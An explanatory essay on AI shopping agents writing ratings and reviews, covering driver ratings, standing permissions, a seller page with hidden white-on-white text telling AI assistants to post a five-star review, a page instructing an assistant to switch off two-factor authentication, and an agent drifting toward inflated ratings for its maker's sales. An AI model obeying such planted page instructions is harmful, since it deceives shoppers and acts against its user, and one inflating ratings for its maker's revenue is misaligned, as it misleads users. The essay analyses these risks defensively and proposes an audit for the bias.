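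A low rating needs more care, because it can lead to somebody losing work. Anthropic's human-review requirement covers AI recommendations that evaluate a worker's performance. The company probably had employers in mind, not passengers, but a platform may use passengers' ratings to decide which drivers to keep. An agent should never give a driver two stars because the car was eight minutes late and the user usually minds lateness.

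If the agent asked for a rating after every ride, answering would take the user only about 50 minutes a year, at ten seconds a time. But the user would be interrupted 300 times, and people who are interrupted that often learn to tap without looking. A weekly list of six rides with the stars left blank would be less annoying, although by Sunday the user will remember Monday's driver less well.

The 2025 Model Spec calls for an agreed "scope of autonomy", which sets out what the assistant may do, when it must pause and when its permission expires. This is useful for instructions like the passenger's, which might become "List my rides on Sunday evening, post the stars I fill in, write nothing, skip the blanks, and check with me again in March." The expiry date matters because people forget standing instructions.

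### A page that tells the agent what to post

Finally, a user asks the agent to order a desk lamp. The seller's page contains an instruction for AI assistants to leave a five-star review to complete the order. It is in white text on a white background, so people can't see it but software can read it.

This is a prompt injection, an attempt to control an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. Google warns its users about the technique, and its examples include an agent posting the user's private information on a public website. The 2025 Model Spec gives text on web pages no authority to instruct the model unless someone with authority has delegated it, and nobody has done so here. The user asked for a lamp, hasn't used it yet and hasn't mentioned a rating. The agent should ignore the line and tell the user about it, since they may not want to buy from a seller who tries this.

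The decision is harder if the user says, "Just follow the steps on the order page," because that gives the agent some authority to act on the page's instructions. But OpenAI's document includes a similar case, in which a user tells the assistant to follow a company's internal web page, and the page includes an instruction to switch off two-factor authentication. The assistant should stop and check with the user. An agent should do the same if the steps on the order page include giving five stars before the parcel has arrived.

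Sellers have a financial incentive to hide text that tells agents to post five-star reviews. In the Facebook groups that He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio studied, a seller had to refund the full price of the product for each fake review, whereas a hidden line of text costs nothing. If a thousand agents placed orders and only 5% followed the instruction, the seller would gain 50 five-star reviews from real customers' accounts, with real purchases and years of normal activity.

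### When the agent's maker earns from the sale

The same agent might sell the user a lamp, help return it and draft the review. The agent's maker would then have an interest in what the review says, because it would rather people were pleased with what they bought. OpenAI lets merchants sell through ChatGPT and also carries advertising. According to its *Ad policies* (2026), the company considers the content and context of a conversation when deciding whether an ad is appropriate. Google has developed a shopping standard for agents with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target.

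OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec barred its models from pursuing revenue for the company as a goal. In a later account of its approach, OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue. The ban on fake reviews in ChatGPT's shopping features, however, applies to merchants, not to OpenAI.

An agent could come to favour praise without anyone planning it. If a company tuned its agent partly on how often people came back to shop, and people who had just written something positive came back more often, the agent could drift towards suggesting four stars where three would be fair. A user with no firm opinion would probably accept the four.

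When an agent's maker has earned a commission on a purchase, the simplest precaution is for the agent not to suggest a star rating. It can ask the user for one and help with the wording of the review, and it should tell the user about the commission, preferably before the user answers.

Outsiders could test for the bias by giving an agent the same purchase records, complaint and past ratings twice, changing only whether the user bought the lamp through the agent's maker or from an unrelated shop. If the agent consistently suggested higher ratings for its maker's sales across a few hundred products, the only remaining explanation would be where the user bought them.
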